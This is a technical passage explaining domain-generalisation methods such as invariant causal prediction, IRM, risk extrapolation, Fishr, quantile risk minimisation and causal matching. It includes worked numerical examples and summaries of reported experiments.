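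Suppose a researcher looks for the causes of crop yield, and the sets {rain, soil} and {rain, fertiliser} both pass the test. Either could be the true set of causes, but only rain belongs to both, so the method reports only rain. A valid test accepts the true set $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the intersection contains nothing outside $S^*$. But the method may report few causes or none. If the domains are all alike, the empty set passes and the method reports nothing. Peters and colleagues proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method can identify every direct cause if, for example, each variable other than $Y$ has its own domain in which an intervention shifts it.

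The researchers tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 normal samples as one domain and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as the other. The method predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against deletions it had not used. Six were right, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Rival methods got one or two of their top eight pairs right. The success rate depended on the settings, and with a looser check of how well the model fitted, 9 of 21 pairs were right.

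With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ subsets to test. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues kept the number manageable by selecting ten candidate causes for each gene and testing subsets of at most three. A small MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets. Arjovsky points out a further problem that faster computers would not solve. A cow can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow", and the stable features of images have to be learned instead.

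### A worked example with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues explain their own method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), with a small regression problem:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

Each $N(0,v)$ is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance $v$. We can think of $X_1$ as rainfall, $Y$ as the level of a river and $X_2$ as a gauge's reading of that level, each measured from its average. Rainfall causes the river level, which causes the reading. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

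In a least-squares regression on one input, the weight is the input's covariance with $Y$ divided by the input's variance. For $X_1$ this is $\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$, whatever the noise level. For $X_2$ it is $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$, which changes with $\sigma^2$. In a regression on both inputs, the weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

| Inputs used | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two domains |
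|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both domains, but its errors are more than ten times as large as those of the other two. Pooled training on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives a weight of 0.0625 to $X_1$ and 0.9375 to the gauge. If the gauge sticks at 1,000 in a test domain, the pooled prediction is too high by about 940 and its squared error is about 880,000, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is unaffected. Group DRO does no better than pooled training. The error of any linear rule is at least as large at $\sigma^2 = 20$ as at 10, so group DRO selects the best weights for the domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$, which put 0.952 on the gauge.

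Feature matching fails here as well. The variances of $X_1$ and $Y$ double from one domain to the other, and the only linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the same distribution in both domains is zero. Matching the distribution of the features given $Y$ wrongly keeps $X_2$ and rejects $X_1$, because given the river level, the reading has the same distribution in both domains but the rainfall doesn't.

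Invariant causal prediction doesn't apply either, because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every domain. With unlimited data it would reject every subset and report nothing. With 1,000 examples per domain, the residual test would easily reject $X_1$ alone. But when $X_2$ is among the inputs, the residual variances differ by only 2% to 4%, usually too little for the test to detect, so the method would usually report the gauge as the cause of the river level.

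### The two-level objective

IRM looks for a feature map on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

This puts the condition on expectations into a form that a computer can optimise. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best prediction from a set of features is the expected label given those features. One classifier can therefore be best in all domains only if that expectation is the same across domains wherever their feature values overlap.

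The objective has two levels because checking a candidate $\phi$ means solving a separate minimisation in each domain. Among the feature maps that pass, the outer minimisation selects the one with the lowest total risk, which rules out useless invariances. In the river example, a feature map that discards both inputs also passes, because the average of $Y$ is 0 in both domains, but its total risk is 60, compared with 30 for $X_1$.

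### The IRMv1 penalty

Solving the inner problems for every candidate is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain is a poor choice of penalty because it can grow as $\phi$ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero. Suppose $\phi$ keeps $X_1$ and multiplies the spurious feature $X_2$ by $c$, and $w$ uses only $X_1$. The best classifier for the domain with $\sigma^2=10$ undoes the scaling by giving the second feature a weight of $0.909/c$. The penalty for this domain is about 1.7 at $c = 1$ and over 8,000 at $c = 0.01$, but drops to zero at $c = 0$, where the spurious feature is gone. Training that starts with some weight on $X_2$ therefore has to pass through very large penalties to reach the right answer.

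The slope of the risk gives a smoother penalty. There is one more complication, which is that halving the classifier's weights and doubling the features leaves the predictions unchanged. A network could exploit this freedom to shrink the penalty without becoming any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues remove it by fixing the classifier at the number 1, so that $\phi(X)$ is itself the prediction. The practical objective, IRMv1, with $\lambda$ again as the penalty weight, is

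$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R_e(\phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R_e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures how the risk in domain $e$ would change if we multiplied all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1.

A zero gradient shows that $w = 1$ is optimal because squared error and cross-entropy are convex in $w$. A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so for every $w$,

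$$R_e(w\cdot\phi) \;\ge\; R_e(\phi) + (w-1)\,\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\phi)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

If the derivative is zero, the right-hand side is $R_e(\phi)$, so no other multiple of the predictions has a lower risk in that domain. If the classifier were a network with several layers, the risk would not generally be convex in its parameters, and a zero gradient could mark a saddle point. Arjovsky calls designing a penalty for such classifiers an open problem.

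In the river example, let $b$ be the weight on $X_2$ and $s$ the sum of the two weights. The derivative is

$$-2\Big(\sigma^2\big[s(1-s)+b(1-b)\big]-b^2\Big).$$

The derivative can be zero at two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 0$ and $s$ is 0 or 1. The only linear rules with no penalty are therefore $\hat Y = X_1$ and $\hat Y = 0$, and $X_1$ has the lower risk. For the pooled solution, the derivative is about +0.59 in one domain and −0.59 in the other, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the risk in the first domain and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second.

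With a finite $\lambda$, some weight stays on the gauge, because a small weight $b$ lowers the risk roughly in proportion to $b$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $b^4$. Even with exact knowledge of both training distributions, the best weight on $X_2$ is about 0.12 when $\lambda$ is 10,000 and 0.06 when it is 100,000. Either weight would still cause a large error if the gauge stuck at 1,000.

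The penalty is also weaker than the full constraint, because it checks only whether a multiple of the predictions would do better, not whether some other function of them would. For example, the constant prediction 0 always has zero penalty, even if the average label differs between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to exclude such cases but left open whether it would miss others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reported versions of Colored MNIST on which IRMv1 fails.

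### How diverse the training domains must be

The main theorem in the IRM paper covers a linear setting in which the causes of $Y$ need not be separate inputs:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = A\,(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The developer sees only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers that a fixed matrix $A$ produces by mixing the stable variables $Z_1$ with other variables $Z_2$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ may be related to $Z_1$ and the noise in any way, and that relation may change between domains. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

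Let $\phi$ be a linear feature map of rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem states that if the training domains are diverse enough, a predictor built on $\phi$ is invariant across the training domains exactly when it is invariant across all domains. The condition, which the paper calls linear general position, has two parts. There must be more than $d - r + d/r$ training domains, and for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

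$$q_e(x) = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon],$$

one for each training domain, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

In the proof, $x$ is the difference between a predictor's weights and the correct ones, so $q_e(x)$ is half the gradient of its squared error in domain $e$. The predictor is optimal in that domain among those built on $\phi$ only if $\phi$ sends $q_e(x)$ to zero. But a map of rank $r$ sends only a space of $d-r$ dimensions to zero. If the vectors $q_e(x)$ from all the training domains span more than that, a predictor with wrong weights cannot be optimal in every domain.

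Two random halves of one dataset add nothing, because they give the same vector. Splitting the data by another variable can produce different domains but may destroy the invariance, for example if we divide the river data by the gauge reading. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with enough domains, the second part of the condition fails only for exceptional combinations of covariance matrices. The theorem can require many domains. With rank 10, it needs 13 for 20 inputs and 853 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

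The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The theorem requires four domains in the river example, but the calculation above needed only two. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two are often enough in practice, but they could not formulate a similar condition for non-linear feature maps and prove that it usually holds. The theorem therefore does not cover the neural networks for which they designed the penalty.

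### The first experiments

The synthetic experiments extend the river example to ten stable and ten spurious inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues tried eight versions of the problem, varying where the noise changed, whether a hidden variable influenced everything else, and whether a matrix scrambled the inputs. They used three training domains, far fewer than the 13 in the theorem, and chose $\lambda$ using one of them. They measured how closely each method recovered the true weights on the causes and how much weight it wrongly gave to the effects. IRM was the most accurate in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of pooled training. Invariant causal prediction put little weight on the effects but also rejected most of the true causes. These problems were close to the ones the theory was written for, so they show that the penalty can work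 under favourable conditions.

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the test domain, averaged over ten runs. Pooled training scored 17.1% on the test domain, and the greyscale network scored 73.0%. IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour, but the relation between its predictions and the labels still differed between domains, especially for very confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that there were too few examples with such confident predictions to estimate the differences well.

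The small size of the penalty helps explain why the method needs careful settings. Suppose a rule uses only colour and assigns 85% probability to the label that colour indicates, matching colour's average accuracy in training. Its derivative is +0.087 in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time and −0.087 where it is right 90% of the time. The squares of these derivatives add up to only about 0.015, while the rule's total cross-entropy is 0.28 lower than that of the shape rule. The shape rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 19, and excluding rules that mix colour and shape requires a larger $\lambda$ still.

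The original experiment used a much larger penalty weight of about 91,257, with a warm-up of 190 out of 501 iterations before the full penalty applied. These settings, listed in *Fishr* (2021), came from a random search over 50 trials. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reran the original code and found that it worked only when the jump in $\lambda$ came after roughly 200 to 300 iterations. Batch normalisation, which rescales the features within each batch of examples, made the results much more consistent, even without a jump. On a modified version of Colored MNIST, the original code did not work well for any timing of the jump. A developer with no data from the test domain could not have used test accuracy to choose when to increase $\lambda$.

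Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that Colored MNIST also cannot show whether IRM is better than matching features within each class, because both methods favour shape over colour. The two methods would disagree if, for instance, one domain had more sevens and fewer nines. The distribution of shapes within the class of high digits would then differ between domains, although each shape would still imply the same label probability.

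### When only the inputs shift

Under covariate shift, IRM offers no advantage in principle, because the raw input is already a stable feature. The function $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ has the lowest possible risk in every domain, so it minimises the pooled training loss and satisfies IRM's constraint. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, IRM and pooled training give the same predictor on the inputs seen in training, and neither has data on other inputs. Risk extrapolation, which followed in 2020, is intended to help with covariate shift as well.

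The penalty can do harm when the model is too simple. Suppose $Y = X^2$ in both domains, the inputs are close to 1 in the first and close to 3 in the second, and the model can only multiply $X$ by a constant. The best constant is about 1 in the first domain and about 3 in the second. Pooled training gives about 2.8, but only a constant of 0 has no penalty in either domain, so a large $\lambda$ pushes the model towards predicting 0 for every input. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to lower the penalty weight for low-capacity models, which brings them closer to pooled training.

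Many image datasets may be close to this case. People who label photographs usually see only the photograph, and if they all label the same image the same way, $P(Y\mid X)$ barely changes from one domain to another. A dialogue at the end of the IRM paper gives this as a reason why pooled training works so well in supervised learning. According to the dialogue, invariance should be more useful when the label comes from a source other than the input, as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

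## 2020: making the training risks equal

IRM detects spurious features by checking whether the best classifier differs across training domains. A simpler check is whether a classifier's risk differs across them. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's error rate differs between the two training domains, while the shape rule's does not. Krueger and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduces *risk extrapolation* (REx), a method based on this difference.

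REx assumes that test domains differ from the training domains in the same ways as the training domains differ from each other, but perhaps by more. If colour is a less reliable guide to the label in one domain than in another, it may be far less reliable in a third. A model whose risk hardly changes between the training domains should then also have a stable risk under a larger shift in the same direction. Training therefore favours risks that are both low and similar across domains. These goals can conflict, and the method may raise the risk in the easiest domain to bring it closer to the others.

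### From group DRO to negative weights

In group DRO, the weights on the training risks sum to 1 and none is negative. *Minimax REx* (MM-REx) keeps the sum at 1 but lets each weight fall as low as $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative:

$$\min_f\; \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\;\lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

For a given model, the maximum puts the lowest permitted weight on every domain except the one with the largest risk, which gets all the rest. With $m$ training domains, that is $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$. For $\lambda_{\min}\le 0$, the quantity to minimise becomes

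$$\max_e R_e(f) \;+\; |\lambda_{\min}| \sum_{e}\Big(\max_{e'} R_{e'}(f) - R_e(f)\Big).$$

At $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the objective is group DRO. Below 0, each domain with a lower risk than the worst one adds a penalty proportional to the gap in risk. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without limit for any model with unequal risks, so only models with equal risks have a finite objective.

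A risk is an average over examples, so a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions, even when some weights are negative. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% of the time in the second. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a new distribution in which the agreement is 1.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 90% = 75%. Weights of 8 and −7 give 10%, the same as in the test domain, whereas a mixture without negative weights always stays between 80% and 90%.

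However, a limit of −7 also permits weights of −7 and 8, under which colour agrees with the label 160% of the time and disagrees −60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues call this a quasiprobability distribution because its values sum to 1 but some are negative. No real domain has such a distribution, so guarding against it may reduce accuracy without any benefit. Negative weights can also make training harder, since subtracting one convex risk from another can give a non-convex function.

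### The variance penalty and the Colored MNIST thresholds

The more practical version is *variance REx* (V-REx), which adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(f) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight, and $\beta=0$ gives pooled training with equal weight on every domain. If any two training risks differ, the variance is positive and the penalty grows without bound as $\beta$ increases, so V-REx also forces equal risks in the limit. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx. They think this may be because its gradient changes smoothly as the risks approach each other.

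The settings have to be large because the variance of the risks is small. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's risks, measured as error rates, are 0.20 and 0.10. Each is 0.05 from their average, so their variance is 0.0025.

| Objective | Colour rule | Shape rule | Shape wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (average risk) | 0.15 | 0.25 | never |
| Group DRO (largest risk) | 0.20 | 0.25 | never |
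| MM-REx | 0.20 − 0.10 λ_min | 0.25 | λ_min is below −0.5 |
| V-REx | 0.30 + 0.0025 β | 0.50 | β is above 80 |

The value of $\beta$ above which V-REx favours shape over colour depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, which the experiments used, it is about 37 for a colour rule that assigns 85% probability to the label indicated by the colour.

These thresholds compare only the two pure rules. A model could instead follow colour on a random fraction $t$ of the images and shape on the rest. Its V-REx objective is $0.50 - 0.20t + 0.0025\beta t^2$, which is lowest at $t = 40/\beta$ once $\beta$ exceeds 40. At the threshold of $\beta = 80$, the best such model still follows colour on half the images, and at $\beta = 10{,}000$ on 0.4% of them. The MM-REx objective is linear in $t$, so the best such model uses only shape once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5.

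Equal risks lead to the shape rule here because the error rate of any fixed model is a linear function of how often colour agrees with the label. If the error rate is the same at 80% and 90% agreement, it is the same at every level, including 50%, where no model can have an error rate below 25%. The shape rule achieves 25%, so no model with equal training risks can beat it.

### When equal risks identify the causes

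Krueger and colleagues proved two theorems about the model with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal across domains. The theorems assume that the inputs include every direct cause of $Y$, that the domains result from interventions on the inputs but not on $Y$, and that the noise in $Y$ is equally large everywhere.

The first theorem is for linear causal models with Gaussian noise and squared error. If every input has three domains that each fix it at a different constant value, the model gives each direct cause its true weight and every other input a weight of zero.

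To see why, let $a_i$ be the true weight of input $X_i$ minus the model's weight, so that the prediction error is $\sum_i a_i X_i + \varepsilon$. Suppose some of these differences are not zero. Among the inputs concerned, pick one, $X_j$, that does not influence any of the others. If an intervention fixes $X_j$ at the value $x$, the error becomes $a_j x + U$, where $U$ stands for all the remaining terms. The intervention has no effect on $U$, so the risk is

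$$a_j^2x^2 + 2a_j\,\mathbb{E}[U]\,x + \mathbb{E}[U^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, and a quadratic takes any value at most twice. Three different values of $x$ therefore cannot all give the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks. The corresponding result of Peters and colleagues needs only one intervention per input, but it requires the whole distribution of the errors to match, a stronger condition than equal risks.

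The second theorem covers any structural causal model and any loss, such as cross-entropy, whose average is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. Among models whose risks are equal under every possible intervention on the inputs, the one with the lowest risk predicts the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes. This causal predictor has the same risk in every domain because its probabilities are always right and the noise is always the same. Any other model gives different probabilities at some input $x$, so it has a higher risk than the causal predictor in the domain where an intervention sets the inputs to $x$. If that model's risks are equal across domains, it is therefore worse in all of them. The theorem requires infinitely many domains, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes.

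### Experiments with REx

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues used Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM settings and changed only the penalty. V-REx scored 68.7% on the test domain and MM-REx 66.1%, close to IRM's 66.9% and far above group DRO and pooled training. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these scores depended on tuning on the test set. A rerun in *Fishr* gave 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. In both experiments, the gap between V-REx and IRM is about as large as the variation between runs, so this dataset gives little reason to prefer either method.

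The case for REx over IRM rests more on covariate shift. In the earlier example, the model can only approximate $Y = X^2$ by a constant times $X$. Pooled training sets the constant to 2.8, which gives squared errors of 3.24 in the domain with inputs near 1 and 0.36 in the domain with inputs near 3. A large IRM penalty favours a constant of 0, which gives errors of 1 and 81. REx with a large penalty weight sets the constant to 2.5, as group DRO would, and the error is 2.25 in both domains. This protection does not extend to new kinds of input, because no weighting of the training domains, positive or negative, can produce an input that none of them contains.

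Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on three variants of Colored MNIST that add covariate shift. The training domains differed in the share of low digits, the share of particular digits within each class, or the share of two shades of red and two of green. V-REx did significantly better than IRM on all three variants. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the strongest imbalances, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants. V-REx can therefore work where IRM does not, but at these imbalances most random settings failed with either method.

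They also tested REx on simulated robots. The learning system received a noisy version of the robot's state, plus a noise-free copy of one or two of its components. The copy was more informative than the noisy state, but they multiplied it by 1 and 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. REx outperformed both IRM and pooled training on two tasks, with settings chosen on a third. Another test used company accounts to predict whether a company's value would rise, with each year from 2014 to 2018 as a domain. REx averaged 55.5%, IRM 55.3% and pooled training 54.6%, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

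Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, tested REx, IRM and a related method on regression. The models had to predict the energy stored in a stretched block of material from a map of its stiffness. In one experiment, the stiff parts were 100 and 90 times as stiff as the rest in the training domains, and 75 and 50 times in the test domains. The three methods beat pooled training in most cases across covariate shift, changes in the mechanism and biased sampling. Yuan and colleagues still saw a compelling need for methods that work across several kinds of shift.

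### When some domains are noisier than others

REx can fail badly if the noise in $Y$ differs between domains. In the river example, a rule with weights $a$ on rainfall and $b$ on the gauge has the risk

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2.$$

The risks at $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ are equal only if the bracket is zero, which means $b=1$ and $a=0$. REx with a very large penalty weight therefore relies entirely on the gauge, and does even worse than pooled training if the gauge sticks. The correct rule, which uses only rainfall, has risks of 10 and 20, so it incurs a large penalty. If the river's noise stayed the same and only the gauge's accuracy changed, equal risks would require $b=0$, and REx would find the correct rule.

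The same pattern appeared when Krueger and colleagues repeated the linear experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues. When the noise varied in the effects of $Y$, REx recovered the true weights about as well as IRM. When it varied in $Y$ itself, REx did poorly. In one version, its mean squared error on the weights of the effects was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each domain's risk to allow for the different noise levels, but this didn't help. The variance of $Y$ also includes variation that its causes explain, so subtracting it does not make the correct rule's risks equal. In the river example, it would turn risks of 10 and 20 into −10 and −20.

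If one hospital's X-rays are blurrier than another's, even the best possible model will make more mistakes on them. Equalising the risks would then mean making worse diagnoses at the hospital with clearer images. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish an inherently noisy domain from one that the model has not yet learned to predict well.

### Replacing the variance with the standard deviation

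Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that nobody had derived V-REx from the idea of extrapolation. MM-REx extends group DRO to a larger set of distributions, but the variance penalty has no such justification. They proposed a small change, *risk variance penalisation* (RVP), which uses the standard deviation $s$ of the training risks:

$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(f) + \lambda\, s\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

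With two training domains, the larger risk is one standard deviation above the average, so RVP is the same as MM-REx with $\lambda = 1-2\lambda_{\min}$. On Colored MNIST, the RVP objective is $0.15+0.05\lambda$ for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower value once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. This is equivalent to the MM-REx threshold of $\lambda_{\min} = -0.5$. With more than two domains, the value of $\lambda$ that reproduces MM-REx generally depends on the model.

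The standard deviation also gives a rule for choosing the penalty weight. If the training domains are random draws from a population of domains, setting $\lambda = 1.96/\sqrt{m}$ makes the objective an approximate upper limit on the average risk in that population, with 97.5% confidence. For three domains, $\lambda$ is about 1.13. For the two domains of Colored MNIST it is about 1.39, which is below 2, so the rule would still select colour. The limit applies to the average risk over domains like those in training and relies on a large-sample approximation that is hard to defend with two domains. On two standard image collections, RVP with this rule came within 1.5 points of pooled training on every test.

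Xie and colleagues also held the two training risks equal on Colored MNIST without trying to make them low, raising their level from 0.5 to thousands. The resulting models did not use the digit's shape. Their best accuracy was almost the same as when the labels were independent of shape, and the model's predictions went from following colour at epoch 100 to following its opposite at epoch 200. A useless model can easily have equal risks, for example by giving every image a 50% probability, so the method depends just as much on keeping the average risk low.

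### Matching gradient variances

*Fishr* extends the comparison from risks to gradients. The gradient of the loss on a single example shows how that example would change the model's weights. Let $v_e$ list the variance of these gradients in domain $e$, with one entry for each weight, and let $\bar v$ be the average over domains. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\big\|v_e-\bar v\big\|^2.$$

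Fishr is closely related to V-REx. For the constant term in the last layer, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, and its average square is the model's mean squared error in that domain, so matching this average across domains means matching their risks. For the other weights in the last layer, the gradient is the same difference multiplied by the value of a feature, so the penalty also compares errors among the examples where that feature is large. Fishr, like REx, can therefore penalise a correct model when one domain is noisier.

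The gradient variances also approximate the curvature of the risk around the final weights, so when they match, a small change in the weights affects each domain's risk to a similar degree. *Fishr* states that theory does not fully justify this approximation, although it was very accurate on Colored MNIST. With the settings chosen for IRM, Fishr scored 71.2% there, or 69.5% when the penalty covered only the last layer, which takes much less computation.

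### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Another relative of REx, *quantile risk minimisation*, replaces the worst-case risk with a level that the risk stays below with a chosen probability. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and test domains are random draws from the same population. Each model then has a distribution of risks across domains, and the method looks for the model whose distribution has the lowest $\alpha$-quantile, where $\alpha$ is the chosen probability. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 minimises the median risk, and setting it to 1 minimises the worst case.

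A developer has only a few training risks to estimate this distribution from. The practical algorithm, EQRM, places a small bell curve on each training risk and adds the curves up. The result extends beyond the largest training risk, so it allows for test domains harder than any in training. A simpler option is to fit a single bell curve to all the risks. The $\alpha$-quantile is then the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the RVP objective. On Colored MNIST, the shape-based predictor has a lower $\alpha$-quantile than the colour-based one once $\alpha$ exceeds about 97.7%.

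As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM selects the model with the lowest risk among those with equal risks. Eastwood and colleagues proved that, in a linear model of $Y$, this is the causal predictor under weaker conditions than Krueger and colleagues had needed. Instead of three interventions per input, they require that any other linear rule whose excess risk over the causal predictor is the same in every training domain must do worse than the causal predictor. This condition is very close to assuming the conclusion, but they give examples of interventions that satisfy it. The noise in $Y$ must still be equal across domains, which they point out is necessary for every method that infers causes from equal risks.

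The approach makes most sense with many domains. On wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ lowered the 90% quantile of the test risks from 2.73 under pooled training to 1.81, and the average from 1.31 to 0.98. With only a few domains, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the model is, but we can no longer interpret it as a probability.

### When to apply the penalty

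Eastwood and colleagues also compared the methods on Colored MNIST from two starting points, a network with random weights and one already given some pooled training. The table shows test accuracy. The same network trained on greyscale images scored 72.1%.

| Method | Random start | After some pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
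| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

The starting point made a difference of 16 to 18 points for IRM, V-REx and EQRM, whereas the choice between these three methods made a difference of less than 3 points.

Krueger and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity and suggested an explanation. If the penalty is strong from the start, before the network has learned any useful features, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to make the same prediction for every image. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, including those with flipped labels. Both training risks are then close to zero, so the penalty has little effect.

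They therefore proposed raising the penalty when the network starts to memorise. A developer can detect this point using held-out images from the training domains. On Colored MNIST, training accuracy rises above held-out accuracy at that point. This rule needs no data from the test domain, but they based it on training runs on Colored MNIST and had not tested it on another task.

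## 2020 to 2021: matching inputs that share the same cause

IRM and REx compare domains through averages over many examples, and class-conditional matching compares distributions of features. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) proposed comparing individual inputs instead. They begin with a small example in which the feature distributions within each class match perfectly across domains, but the classifier still fails in a new domain.

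The model takes two inputs, $x_1 = x_c + \alpha_d$ and $x_2 = \alpha_d$, and the label is 1 if $x_c \ge 0$. Suppose $x_c$ is the level of some substance in a patient's blood, relative to the threshold for a diagnosis. Each domain $d$ is a laboratory whose instrument adds a constant error $\alpha_d$. Then $x_1$ is the patient's reading and $x_2$ is the reading for a blank sample. Within each range in the table, all values are equally likely.

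| | Training lab 1 | Training lab 2 | Test lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument error α | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| True level, label 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| True level, label 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Reading x₁, label 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Reading x₁, label 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

In the training labs, the instrument errors exactly cancel the differences between the patients, so $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class. The rule "label 1 if $x_1 \ge 1.5$" is right for every training patient. In the test lab, it detects only the quarter of positive patients whose level is above 1.5, so its accuracy falls to 62.5%. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the true level and gives 100% accuracy everywhere, but its distribution within each class differs between the training labs, so class-conditional matching penalises it. IRM and REx can't distinguish the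 two rules, because neither makes any errors in training.

### The slab experiment

Class-conditional matching fails in the laboratory example because the stable feature's distribution within each class changes between domains. Mahajan and colleagues argue that it would not fail in this way if that distribution stayed the same. In their second example the distribution does stay the same, but class-conditional matching still does badly.

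Each example again has two inputs. The first is simple and spurious. In the first training domain, it is always positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. Random noise near zero replaces it in 10% of examples in the second training domain and in all examples in the test domain. The second input is stable but harder to learn. Its range contains seven slabs with alternating labels, and the slab indicates the right label 90% of the time in every domain.

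Pooled training scored 57.6% on the test domain, where guessing would score 50%. Class-conditional MMD scored 58.9%, C-DANN 55.9% and class-conditional CORAL 64.7%. *Perfect matching*, which penalises feature differences between examples that share a slab but come from different domains, scored 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that networks learn the simple input first and keep relying on it, because a slight shift in its values is enough to satisfy the class-conditional penalty.

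The comparison favours perfect matching, which had the slab number of every training example while the other methods did not. The network trained with perfect matching also still used the simple input, since it scored 99.9% and 97.8% on the training domains and a rule based on the slabs alone would be right at most 90% of the time. If all its errors in the second domain fell on the 10% of examples where the simple input was noisy, it was right on 78% of those, about the same as in the test domain. The same calculation for pooled training gives 60%. Perfect matching therefore seems to have trained the network to use the slabs when the simple input is uninformative. A test domain in which the simple input indicated the wrong label would have been harder.

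### The object-based causal model

The explanation of Mahajan and colleagues rests on a structural causal model. Its central variable is the *object* $o$, the thing that an image shows, such as a particular patient or a particular handwritten digit. Some objects may be more common in one domain than in another. The object determines the *causal features* $x_c$, for example the state of the patient's lungs. The object and the domain $d$ together produce the domain-dependent features $x_a$, such as the position of the lungs in the frame and the brightness. Both sets of features produce the image $x$, but only the causal features influence the label $y$:

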